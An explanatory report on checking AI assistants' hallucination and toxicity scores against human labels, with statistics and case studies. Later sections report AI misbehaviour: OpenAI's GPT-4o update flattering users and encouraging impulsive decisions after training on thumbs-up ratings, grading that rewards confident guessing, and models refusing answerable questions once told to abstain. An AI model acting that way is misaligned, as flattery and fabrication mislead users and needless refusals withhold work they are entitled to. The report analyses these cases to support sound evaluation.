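Nothing in them should raise a toxicity score. A general chatbot might do better than Shankar expects. She says in the demonstration that ChatGPT usually approves such traces and misses the nuance. But when Husain tries it on the first one, it flags that the assistant ignored the customer's request about the bathroom.

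Husain reviewed about 100 traces and wrote notes on about 40 errors. He and Shankar say on Lenny's Podcast that the largest group was 17 problems with the flow of conversation, such as awkward replies or missing context. Husain says these problems, missed handovers to staff, and trouble with rescheduling together made up more than 60% of all the problems.

These counts are good enough to decide what to look at first, but they are not precise. If the 17 problems came from 17 different conversations in a random sample of 100, the rate across all conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 26%. The ranking also depends on how broad the categories are. Husain likes to divide conversation flow into smaller categories, and if he split it three ways, missed handovers might rank first.

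The notes led to at least one simple fix. Vo (2025), in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*, reports that the assistant couldn't work out what "tomorrow" meant because its instructions didn't include the current date. Husain reports that the assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates such as "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these failures and raised the assistant's success rate with dates from 33% to 95%.

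That is a large improvement on a problem users actually had. But Husain doesn't publish the number of test cases, or say whether customers booked more tours or complained less afterwards. He also chose this company as a teaching example, so its results may be better than usual. Nobody has reported running a hallucination score on the same traces, which would show how many of the 40 or so errors it missed.

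## How to check a score against human judgement

To check how useful a score is for its own product, a team can have people label a few hundred conversations and compare their labels with the score's flags. This is simple to do, but careless sampling or the wrong statistic can make a useless score look accurate. Most of this section uses the example of an invented bank whose assistant sends 10,000 replies a month. The bank's team has installed a ready-made faithfulness score and wants to know whether it can use the score's flags as a proxy for wrong answers.

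### Defining the failure

The team first picks one kind of failure from its error analysis and words it so that a reviewer can answer yes or no. For example, a bank's team could use "The reply gives a fee, limit or deadline that differs from the bank's current terms", but not "The reply is unhelpful", which two reviewers would apply differently.

The definition of failure should be based on the product's purpose rather than on what the score computes. Otherwise, reviewers would accept a reply that quotes a fee from an outdated page, which the score also passes. Reviewers can also note whether the reply failed the customer in some other way. The team then learns how well the score detects the chosen failure and how well it tracks failures overall.

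*AI Evals* recommends pass-or-fail labels over ratings from 1 to 5. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often choose a middle value to avoid a hard decision.

The definition of a failure will probably change once people start to use it. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers build automatic checks for a program that picks out well-known names in tweets. The developers graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a tool looked for checks that matched their grades. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One gave bad grades to outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

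The paper calls this criteria drift. It makes a comparison with a score unreliable, because reviewers apply a different rule in the first hour than in the last. The bank's reviewers should treat their first few dozen labels as practice, write down the rule they arrive at, and then relabel the early replies.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never settle completely, because people form them in response to what the model produces. Their study can't show whether this is true, because it followed only nine developers working for up to 40 minutes on a practice task. But the possibility is a good reason to review the definition after a change of model or prompt, when replies may raise cases that nobody had thought about.

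### Choosing the conversations

Suppose 5% of the bank's replies contain the failure. A random sample of 200 would include about 10 failures, too few to distinguish a score that catches 60% of failures from one that catches 90%. Teams usually address this by adding flagged replies, where failures should be more common, though *AI Evals* advises keeping some random traces in every batch.

Extra flagged replies distort the results unless the team weights them. Say the score flags 1,350 of the month's 10,000 replies, and reviewers label 100 flagged replies and 100 of the 8,650 others:

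| | Replies labelled | Failures found | Replies each one stands for | Estimated failures in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 13.5 | 405 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 1 | 86.5 | 87 |

Without weights, the score seems to have caught 30 of 31 failures, a true positive rate of 97%. With weights, it caught about 405 of 492, or 82%. Weighting raises the true negative rate from 59% to 90%. The weighted counts also give a failure rate of 4.9% for the whole month.

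The estimated true positive rate depends heavily on the single failure found among the unflagged replies. It would be 70% if reviewers had found two and 100% if they had found none. The team should therefore use most of its extra labels on unflagged replies, even though nearly all of them will be fine.

### Labelling without seeing the score

Reviewers who can see a score's flag may go along with it, so they should label before seeing it. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful procedure for testing a package for the statistics language R, which computes Ragas-style scores, against two human annotators. The annotators got the same written instructions and could not search the web, use AI tools or draw on outside knowledge. Neither saw the other's labels or the score's, and they could not discuss their labels until both had finished. In unclear cases they went by the most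 literal evidence on the screen and could leave a note.

The bank should copy all of this except the ban on outside knowledge. That ban suits a test of faithfulness, but the bank's reviewers have to check the current terms. They need the terms and the whole conversation on the screen, with flagged and unflagged replies in random order so that they can't tell from a reply's position whether it was flagged.

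Checking a score against human judgement takes a moderate amount of reviewer time. For *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of five languages label answers that language models had written from Wikipedia passages. Labelling in English took about five and a half minutes per question. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 18 hours to label 200 replies.

### Getting reviewers to agree

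If two reviewers often disagree, nobody can say whether the score is right. At least two people should therefore label some of the same replies independently. The team can then measure how often the reviewers agree and look at the replies they disagree on.

Better instructions can make a large difference. In an early pilot, Cruz Blandón and colleagues asked three annotators to mark each sentence in 10 answers as supported or as one of several types of mistake, such as "nuance meaning shift". Agreement was very low. With fewer types, it reached only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They studied the disagreements and made four changes:

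- Annotators followed a flow chart of questions instead of choosing from a list.
- They first decided between "supported", "not supported" and "challenging to determine", and only then gave a detailed reason.
- The "challenging to determine" label was new, so nobody had to guess.
- Numbers replaced the names of the detailed reasons, which people had interpreted in different ways.

Agreement on the main decision rose to 0.81. The pilots were small, and the team had held more calibration rounds by then, so practice may explain part of the increase. In the finished dataset, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.93, measured on 10 questions per language.

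Agreement on the detailed reasons stayed low even after this work, and Cruz Blandón and colleagues think some of the disagreement can't be removed. If the bank's reviewers agree only on pass or fail, it can still count failures, but it shouldn't put much trust in a chart of the reasons.

The written guidelines also helped LLM judges. When Cruz Blandón and colleagues added them to the prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.6% for GPT-4o mini and from 66.7% to 72.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B. A team that writes a clear rule for its reviewers may therefore also improve its LLM judge by adding that rule to the prompt.

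When building MEMERAG, Cruz Blandón and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time, because passages written in different years could conflict. This made the annotators' task clearer, but it means the labels do not cover changing fees, which worry the bank most.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Many teams report how often a score and a person give the same label. When failures are rare, this figure is high for almost any score. Suppose a person and a score each mark 20 of 1,000 statements as unsupported, but only four statements are marked by both. The person alone marked 16 and the score alone marked another 16, so they agree on the other 968, or 96.8%. But the score found only four of the 20 failures, a true positive rate of 20%.

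Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected if each had marked the same number of statements at random, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here, the probability that both would mark a statement by chance is 0.02 × 0.02, and the probability that both would leave it unmarked by chance is 0.98 × 0.98. These sum to *p*ₑ = 0.9608, so κ = (0.968 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.18.

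Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the share of statements the person flagged and the share the score flagged. In this example the estimate is 0.039, so AC1 is 0.97. A score that flagged nothing would agree with the person on 98% of statements. Its AC1 would be 0.98, slightly higher than that of the score that found four failures, but its kappa would be zero. AC1 is useful for checking that reviewers broadly apply the same rule, but it can't show whether a score finds rare failures.

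Rehman and colleagues provide a real case. They asked 30 questions about each of three documents, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the retrieved text supported each statement in the answers. These are the results for faithfulness:

| Document | Statements | Score and people: raw agreement | Score and people: kappa | Two people: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
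| Policy brief on social media | 175 | 93.1% | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong, based on the raw figures and AC1. They attribute the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two people labelled the same statements and their kappas were much higher.

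The published figures for the policy brief imply that one annotator marked seven statements as unsupported and the other marked 15, including the same seven. The score flagged only one statement, which neither annotator had marked. A team that saw only "93% agreement" would have adopted a score that found none of the failures. GPT-4o mini is an old, cheap model and a current one might do better, but raw agreement wouldn't show whether it did.

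*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) found the same gap with newer judges on humanitarian situation reports. All four judges reached the study's planned threshold of 0.7 for raw agreement with human labels, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.7 for kappa. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on items from professionals' reports and 0.47 on items from machine-written reports. Kappa depends partly on how common each label is, so Luna's accuracy may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. Still, the bank should test its score on its own assistant's replies, not on tidy examples written by its staff.

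### When experts disagree

The two annotators of the policy brief found failure rates of 4% and 9%. A team that hired only one of them would have reported one rate without knowing that the other was possible.

*AI Evals* nevertheless recommends a single expert for most small and medium-sized companies, because one person can decide quickly and apply one standard. When several people label, it advises them to work independently, discuss the cases they disagree on, add a rule or example for each, and relabel the affected replies. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records why. Even if it relies on one expert, the bank would be wise to have a second person label about 50 replies, to learn how much the labels depend on the choice of expert.

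Another option is to drop the disputed cases. Cruz Blandón and colleagues did this when they tested judges, leaving out sentences that annotators had labelled too hard to determine. At most 3.2% of sentences in any language had that label, so leaving them out made little difference. In a product with many borderline replies, dropping them would make the score look better than it will be in use.

How closely people agree with each other also shows what the team can reasonably expect from a score. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, is a formal way to compare a score with human labelers. At least three people label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the score and that person match the others' labels. The score passes if, for at least half of the people, it does about as well as the person left out,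 with an allowance for its lower cost.

A score that passes this test could replace one of these reviewers, though the reviewers may all be wrong. The test can also be unreliable when failures are rare. If only two of 100 replies are failures, a score that flags nothing will match the other reviewers on almost every item, so the sample needs a good share of failures.

### Setting the threshold on one set and testing on another

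Once the labels are reliable, the team can adjust the score's threshold, or a judge's prompt, to match them better. It then needs labels on different replies for the final test. A threshold chosen as the best of 20 will suit the quirks of the replies used to choose it, and will probably do worse on new ones.

For an LLM judge, *AI Evals* suggests labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and dividing them into three sets. Between 10% and 20% can serve as examples in the judge's prompt, 40% to 45% are for development, and the rest form a test set that stays unused until the end. It recommends having 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test sets.

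Suppose the bank's test set has 50 failures and 150 acceptable replies. Reviewers collected them by reading about 1,000 random replies over several months, keeping every failure and a random selection of the rest. The score flags 40 of the failures and 15 of the acceptable replies, so its true positive rate is 80% and its true negative rate is 90%. Each rate is calculated within one group, so neither is distorted by failures making up a quarter of the test set but far less of the live traffic.

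These rates are less precise than they look. The 95% interval is 67% to 89% for the true positive rate and 84% to 94% for the true negative rate. If the check were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

### Correcting the failure rate

The score flags 13.5% of the bank's live replies, but some of those flags are false alarms, and it misses some failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

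Call the real failure rate *r*. The flagged replies are the failures that the score catches plus the acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = *r* × true positive rate + (1 − *r*) × (1 − true negative rate)

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (flagged share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

For the bank, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035/0.70, or 5%. The flagged share, 13.5%, was nearly three times that. With these error rates, the flagged share is higher than the true failure rate when fewer than a third of replies fail, and lower when more than a third do.

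The corrected figure is very sensitive to the true negative rate. If that rate were 0.87 instead of 0.90, the corrected figure would be 0.005/0.67, or less than 1%. The labels can't rule this out, because 0.87 is well inside the interval for the true negative rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval around the corrected figure that includes the uncertainty in both error rates and the flagged share. For the bank, it runs from 0% to 11%.

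Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the true negative rate, because 95% of replies are acceptable and a small error in how often the score flags them changes the total a lot. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for instance with 10 labels of each type, to find out which type the team needs more of. The bank's reviewers had already read about 950 acceptable replies but kept only 150. If they had kept all 950 and found the same true negative rate, the interval would have been 2% to 8%.

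The bank could also have ignored the score and counted failures in a random sample of replies. Fifty failures in 1,000 replies is a rate of 5%, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. Even 10 failures in 200 random replies would give an interval of 3% to 9%, which is narrower than the interval for the corrected estimate from the 200-reply test set. When failures are rare, the correction is mainly useful in later months, when the team can apply the same error rates to new traffic without labelling it, as long as those rates stay the same.

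### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The error rates may well change. Godbole and Jia tested the correction on four collections of claims, each with output from six language models. They measured an evaluator's error rates on one model's claims and used them to correct the estimated rates for the other five. They also tried two ways of choosing a new threshold from the same labels. The table shows the average error of the estimated rates, in percentage points:

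| Claims from | No correction | Corrected with the formula | Threshold tuned to match the labelled rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web searches | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four collections. Much of the added error came from measuring the evaluator's error rates on output from a model that made few mistakes. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, which left very few examples for measuring how many the evaluator caught. Corrections based on that model were wrong by 66 points on average, while those based on any of the four weaker models were wrong by about two points, which was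 better than no correction. On the recent news summaries, however, the formula made the estimates worse whichever model supplied the labels.

To match the labelled rate, the team moves the threshold until the score flags as many claims as people marked, so that misses and false alarms cancel out. This reduced the average error on every collection. Tuning for balanced accuracy made the rate estimates worse on every collection, so a threshold that is good for sorting individual replies can be bad for estimating a rate.

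This method needs a continuous score, since a judge that only outputs yes or no has no threshold to move. The balance also holds only near the failure rate at which the team set it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies fail, and the score flags 30 of them plus 20 false alarms, which gives the correct total of 50. If failures double to 100, it will flag about 60 of them plus about 19 false alarms. The dashboard will then show a rise from 5% to 7.9%, when the real rate has risen to 10%.

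Comparing two versions of a product is even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions with known answers to test what happens when the same judge error rates are used to correct two models' scores. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded a tie.

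The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so error rates measured on one model's answers did not apply to the other's. The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, made this worse. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and here it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. If the bank compares two versions of its assistant, it should label replies from both.

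### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts with the human labels and uses the score only to adjust them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Fiedler tested a later version, which estimates the failure rate like this:

*r* = labelled failure rate + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample)

Suppose the bank's reviewers label 200 random replies and find 12 failures, a rate of 6%. The score flags 15% of these replies but only 13.5% of the whole month's. The sample therefore has too many flagged replies, and probably too many failures, so the estimate should come down a little. The multiplier λ sets the size of this correction, and the method uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For the bank's score, λ is about 0.28, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 0.28 × (13.5% − 15%), or 5.6%.

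If the score is useless, λ in prediction-powered inference falls to about zero and the team is left with its own count, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference was the only method that clearly put the right model ahead, although it estimated the gap at 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8.

Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample that represents the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate can be biased when the mix of replies changes, for example if questions about overdraft fees double in January. Their own method stays unbiased in that case if the score's error rates don't change. A team with fresh labels each month should therefore prefer prediction-powered inference, while a team that has to rely on old labels can only use Lee and colleagues' method and assume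 that the error rates have stayed the same.

The saving in labels is often small. It depends on the squared correlation between the score and the human labels, which is about 0.20 for the bank. With the score, 200 labels are as informative as 250 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats a judge as too poor to use when this figure is below 0.2, so the bank's score is borderline. The retailer's faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.09 with failures of any kind, which gives a squared figure of 0.008. That score would add as much information as fewer than two extra labels.

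The same paper requires the team to tune the judge on different replies from those used for the correction, and to apply the correction however good the agreement looks.

### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone who publishes results from an LLM judge. They should state whether the figure is raw or corrected, which method produced it, how many labels they used and which model's output the labels came from. They should also report the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and give intervals and explain what uncertainty those cover. If they compare two systems, they should show whether the judge's rates differ between them. When the judge is weak or the rates differ, they should make a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever method gives the best result.

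The bank could report this in a few lines: "The score flagged 13.5% of October's replies. We estimate that 5% gave a wrong fee, limit or deadline (95% interval 0% to 11%), using the Rogan–Gladen correction and 200 labelled replies from the current version. The score flagged 80% of failures (67% to 89%) and passed 90% of acceptable replies (84% to 94%)." A manager will see from this that the score can't yet show whether the assistant is improving.

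### Whether the score moves with the failures

A team that uses a score as a proxy mostly wants to know whether the product is improving. To test whether the score tracks improvement, the team labels a random sample from each release and checks whether the score and the number of labelled failures change together from one release to the next. Comparing changes gives better evidence than comparing levels, because both figures may improve over a year for unrelated reasons.

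Here is how the test might go for the retailer from earlier sections. The figures are invented and assume that the score is as accurate as before, apart from the extra false alarms in the last row:

| Release | Failures per 1,000 conversations | Change | Faithfulness flags per 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 100 | | 39 | |
| Staff delete the outdated returns page | 60 | −40 | 40 | +1 |
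| A new prompt halves unsupported statements | 54 | −6 | 36 | −4 |
| The assistant hands over when asked | 34 | −20 | 37 | +1 |
| The retailer adds other companies' goods, with terms spread over several pages | 34 | 0 | 69 | +32 |

The score fell after only the smallest of the three improvements, and rose sharply when nothing had got worse for customers. A team that judged releases by this score would have kept the new prompt and might have reversed the last change. Reviewers should record the kind of each failure they find, so the team can see which failures the score still tracks.

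A real test would be noisier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 6%, the retailer would need to label about 720 conversations from each release. It can label fewer if it runs the old and new versions on the same customer questions and compares the paired replies. It also needs several releases, because a score unrelated to failures would still move in the right direction half the time by chance, and five times out of five about once in 32 tries.

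If only the judge is new, a team can repeat the check on replies that people have already labelled. If the assistant has a new model, prompt or set of documents, its replies may fail in new ways, so the team needs new labels.

*AI Evals* recommends a fresh review of at least 100 traces after any significant change, incident, rise in complaints or unexplained shift in a metric. It also suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week between these reviews, which the teams its authors have seen typically do every two to four weeks. The weekly traces are enough to notice a new kind of failure, but far too few to test whether the score still tracks the old ones. The retailer could combine the weekly labels until it has enough for that test, as long as they all come from the same release.

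## What has followed from relying on unchecked scores

The evidence on consequences comes from individual cases in research, product releases, advertising and law. The measure clearly contributed to what went wrong in some cases and was at most a background factor in others.

### Perspective as filter, labeller and judge

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models. They report that Google and DeepMind filtered training text this way and that Cohere used a related method. Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training new toxicity classifiers and for methods that steer a model away from toxic language. They then graded the results with Perspective or with benchmarks labelled with it.

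Testing a new classifier against Perspective's labels hides Perspective's errors. Suppose Perspective mislabels 100 of 1,000 texts. A new classifier that gives every text the same label as Perspective, mistakes included, scores 100%, while one that labels every text correctly scores 90%. A developer who trusted this comparison would choose the classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes.

Filtering training data with Perspective has a similar effect. Perspective over-flags African-American English and harmless text about LGBTQ people, so the filter removes too much of both. A model trained on the remaining data becomes worse at handling such text and may produce less of it, in which case Perspective flags less of its output and the model's score improves.

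Direct evidence supports the filtering step. Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective and found the damage only because they also used human raters and measured how well the model predicted different groups' language. The evidence for the whole circle is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge relying on a literature search and qualitative evidence, and they did not measure how much error the circle added to any model.

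### The closure of Perspective

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity service.

After that date, nobody can score a new model the same way as an old one. Hartmann and colleagues have archived 5.9 million scores from 77 datasets. The archive identifies the texts but doesn't include them, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some of the social media posts may no longer exist. Researchers can run a replacement classifier on the surviving texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for such historical comparisons and using human labels for new evaluations where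 possible.

The main cause of this loss is that researchers depended on a service they didn't control, since even a valid score would have disappeared in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues contrast the service with Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that passed from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing. They have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labelling guidelines.

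Earlier validation would still have made the change easier. A retailer with a few hundred labelled conversations can test a new classifier on them before switching. Without those labels, it won't know whether a jump in its toxicity rate after the switch comes from the new classifier or from its assistant.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

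OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' unease. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release.

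The problem was more a missing measure than a faulty hallucination or toxicity score. A toxicity score would miss flattery because, like the health shop's reply about heart tablets, it isn't rude. Flattery may also contain no factual claim, which leaves nothing for a hallucination score to measure. OpenAI ran hallucination evaluations, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release.

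The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests then used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings has an advantage in a test that counts them, so the good result was weaker evidence than an independent measure would have provided.

OpenAI says it made the wrong decision but is less certain why the model changed. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the flattery. Outsiders can't check this. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the case doesn't show that expert unease should always override good scores.

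OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measures or expert judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

### How grading can reward guessing

A score can also encourage the failure people want to reduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models rewards them for guessing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

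Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its instructions suggest that a passable answer with some invented content may score higher.

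In an invented example, two models take a 100-question test, and both can answer 60 of the questions correctly. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the second guesses on all 40 and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Grading rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each correct answer | 60 | 70 |
| The same, minus 1 for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| The same, minus 3 for each wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

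Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

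They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. A product team knows both, so it is better placed to do this. Suppose a correct answer from the retailer's assistant saves £3 of staff time, a wrong one costs £27, and handing the customer over to a person counts as zero. The assistant should then answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

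*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident replies, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

Other work suggests limits to the argument. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may answer wrongly because it confidently repeats a common misconception, not because it is guessing. A penalty for answering when unsure wouldn't prevent this. The paper also notes that a grader looking for an exact match may reject a valid answer that is missing from its list. A penalty would make that grading mistake lower the model's score even more.

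Reducing hallucination can also make a model less useful. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped hallucinating when told to abstain if they lacked evidence. Both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. This was a small test on old models, but any team that rewards abstention should check for the same effect. Kalai and colleagues observe that it is easy to build a program that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else.

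Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but they don't show how much of any model's hallucination comes from this incentive. To measure that, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models, one under ordinary grading and one under a rule that doesn't reward guessing, and compare them.

### Advertised error rates for clinical software

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. The company had announced a total of more than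 5.4 million summaries across all its customers.

It is very hard to show that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error. To be 95% confident of this, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. An automatic detector could do most of the reading, but the result would then depend on how many errors it missed. If it caught only one severe error in ten, the measured rate would be a tenth of the true rate.

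In 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement that he described as the first of its kind. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The company told HIPAA Journal the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can cancel it after one year. Smarter Technologies announced in September 2025 that it had bought Pieces and would use its software in a new product for clinical notes.

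The case shows that an advertised hallucination rate can lead to legal action. No court ruled on whether the figures were accurate, and the case doesn't establish that a patient came to harm.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and an executive at its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the results, and graded the answers by hand.

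An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Incomplete answers were refusals, irrelevant replies, or correct statements without a citation. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
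| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved its rate by leaving most questions without a complete answer. When it did give a complete answer, that answer was about twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI.

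The advertising and the test also used different definitions of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues accept that LexisNexis's claim could be true in the narrow sense that its links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real opinion by someone else. A measure that checked only whether the cited opinion existed would have passed that answer.

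Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions it wasn't designed for, and said the researchers should have used Westlaw's tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company then gave the researchers access to that tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated nearly twice as often.

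Longer answers may explain part of Westlaw's higher error rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more places for an error. But if the error rate rose in proportion to length, Lexis+ AI's 17% would become about 27% at Westlaw's length, still below Westlaw's 33%.

The study is good evidence that the marketing gave too favourable a picture. A fourth person, grading only from the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers, with a kappa of 0.77. The hallucination rates are less useful as an estimate of everyday errors, because the questions were chosen to include known difficulties such as overturned cases and false premises. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.

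The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the test came before LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal, both released in 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found that four other AI products, including ChatGPT, were more accurate than lawyers on 200 research questions. But LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the result doesn't show whether their tools have improved.

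A narrow definition can miss errors like those in *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A lawyer had drafted two briefs using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The three citations that the court questioned were to real authorities, but the quotations were not real. The briefs also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld that sentence. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and replaced him, which delayed his client's case.

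The lawyer admitted that he hadn't checked the draft properly, and he didn't claim to have relied on an advertised error rate, so this outcome can't be attributed to a hallucination score. The court cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when it warned lawyers that even tools from trusted providers can introduce errors.

### What officials ask for

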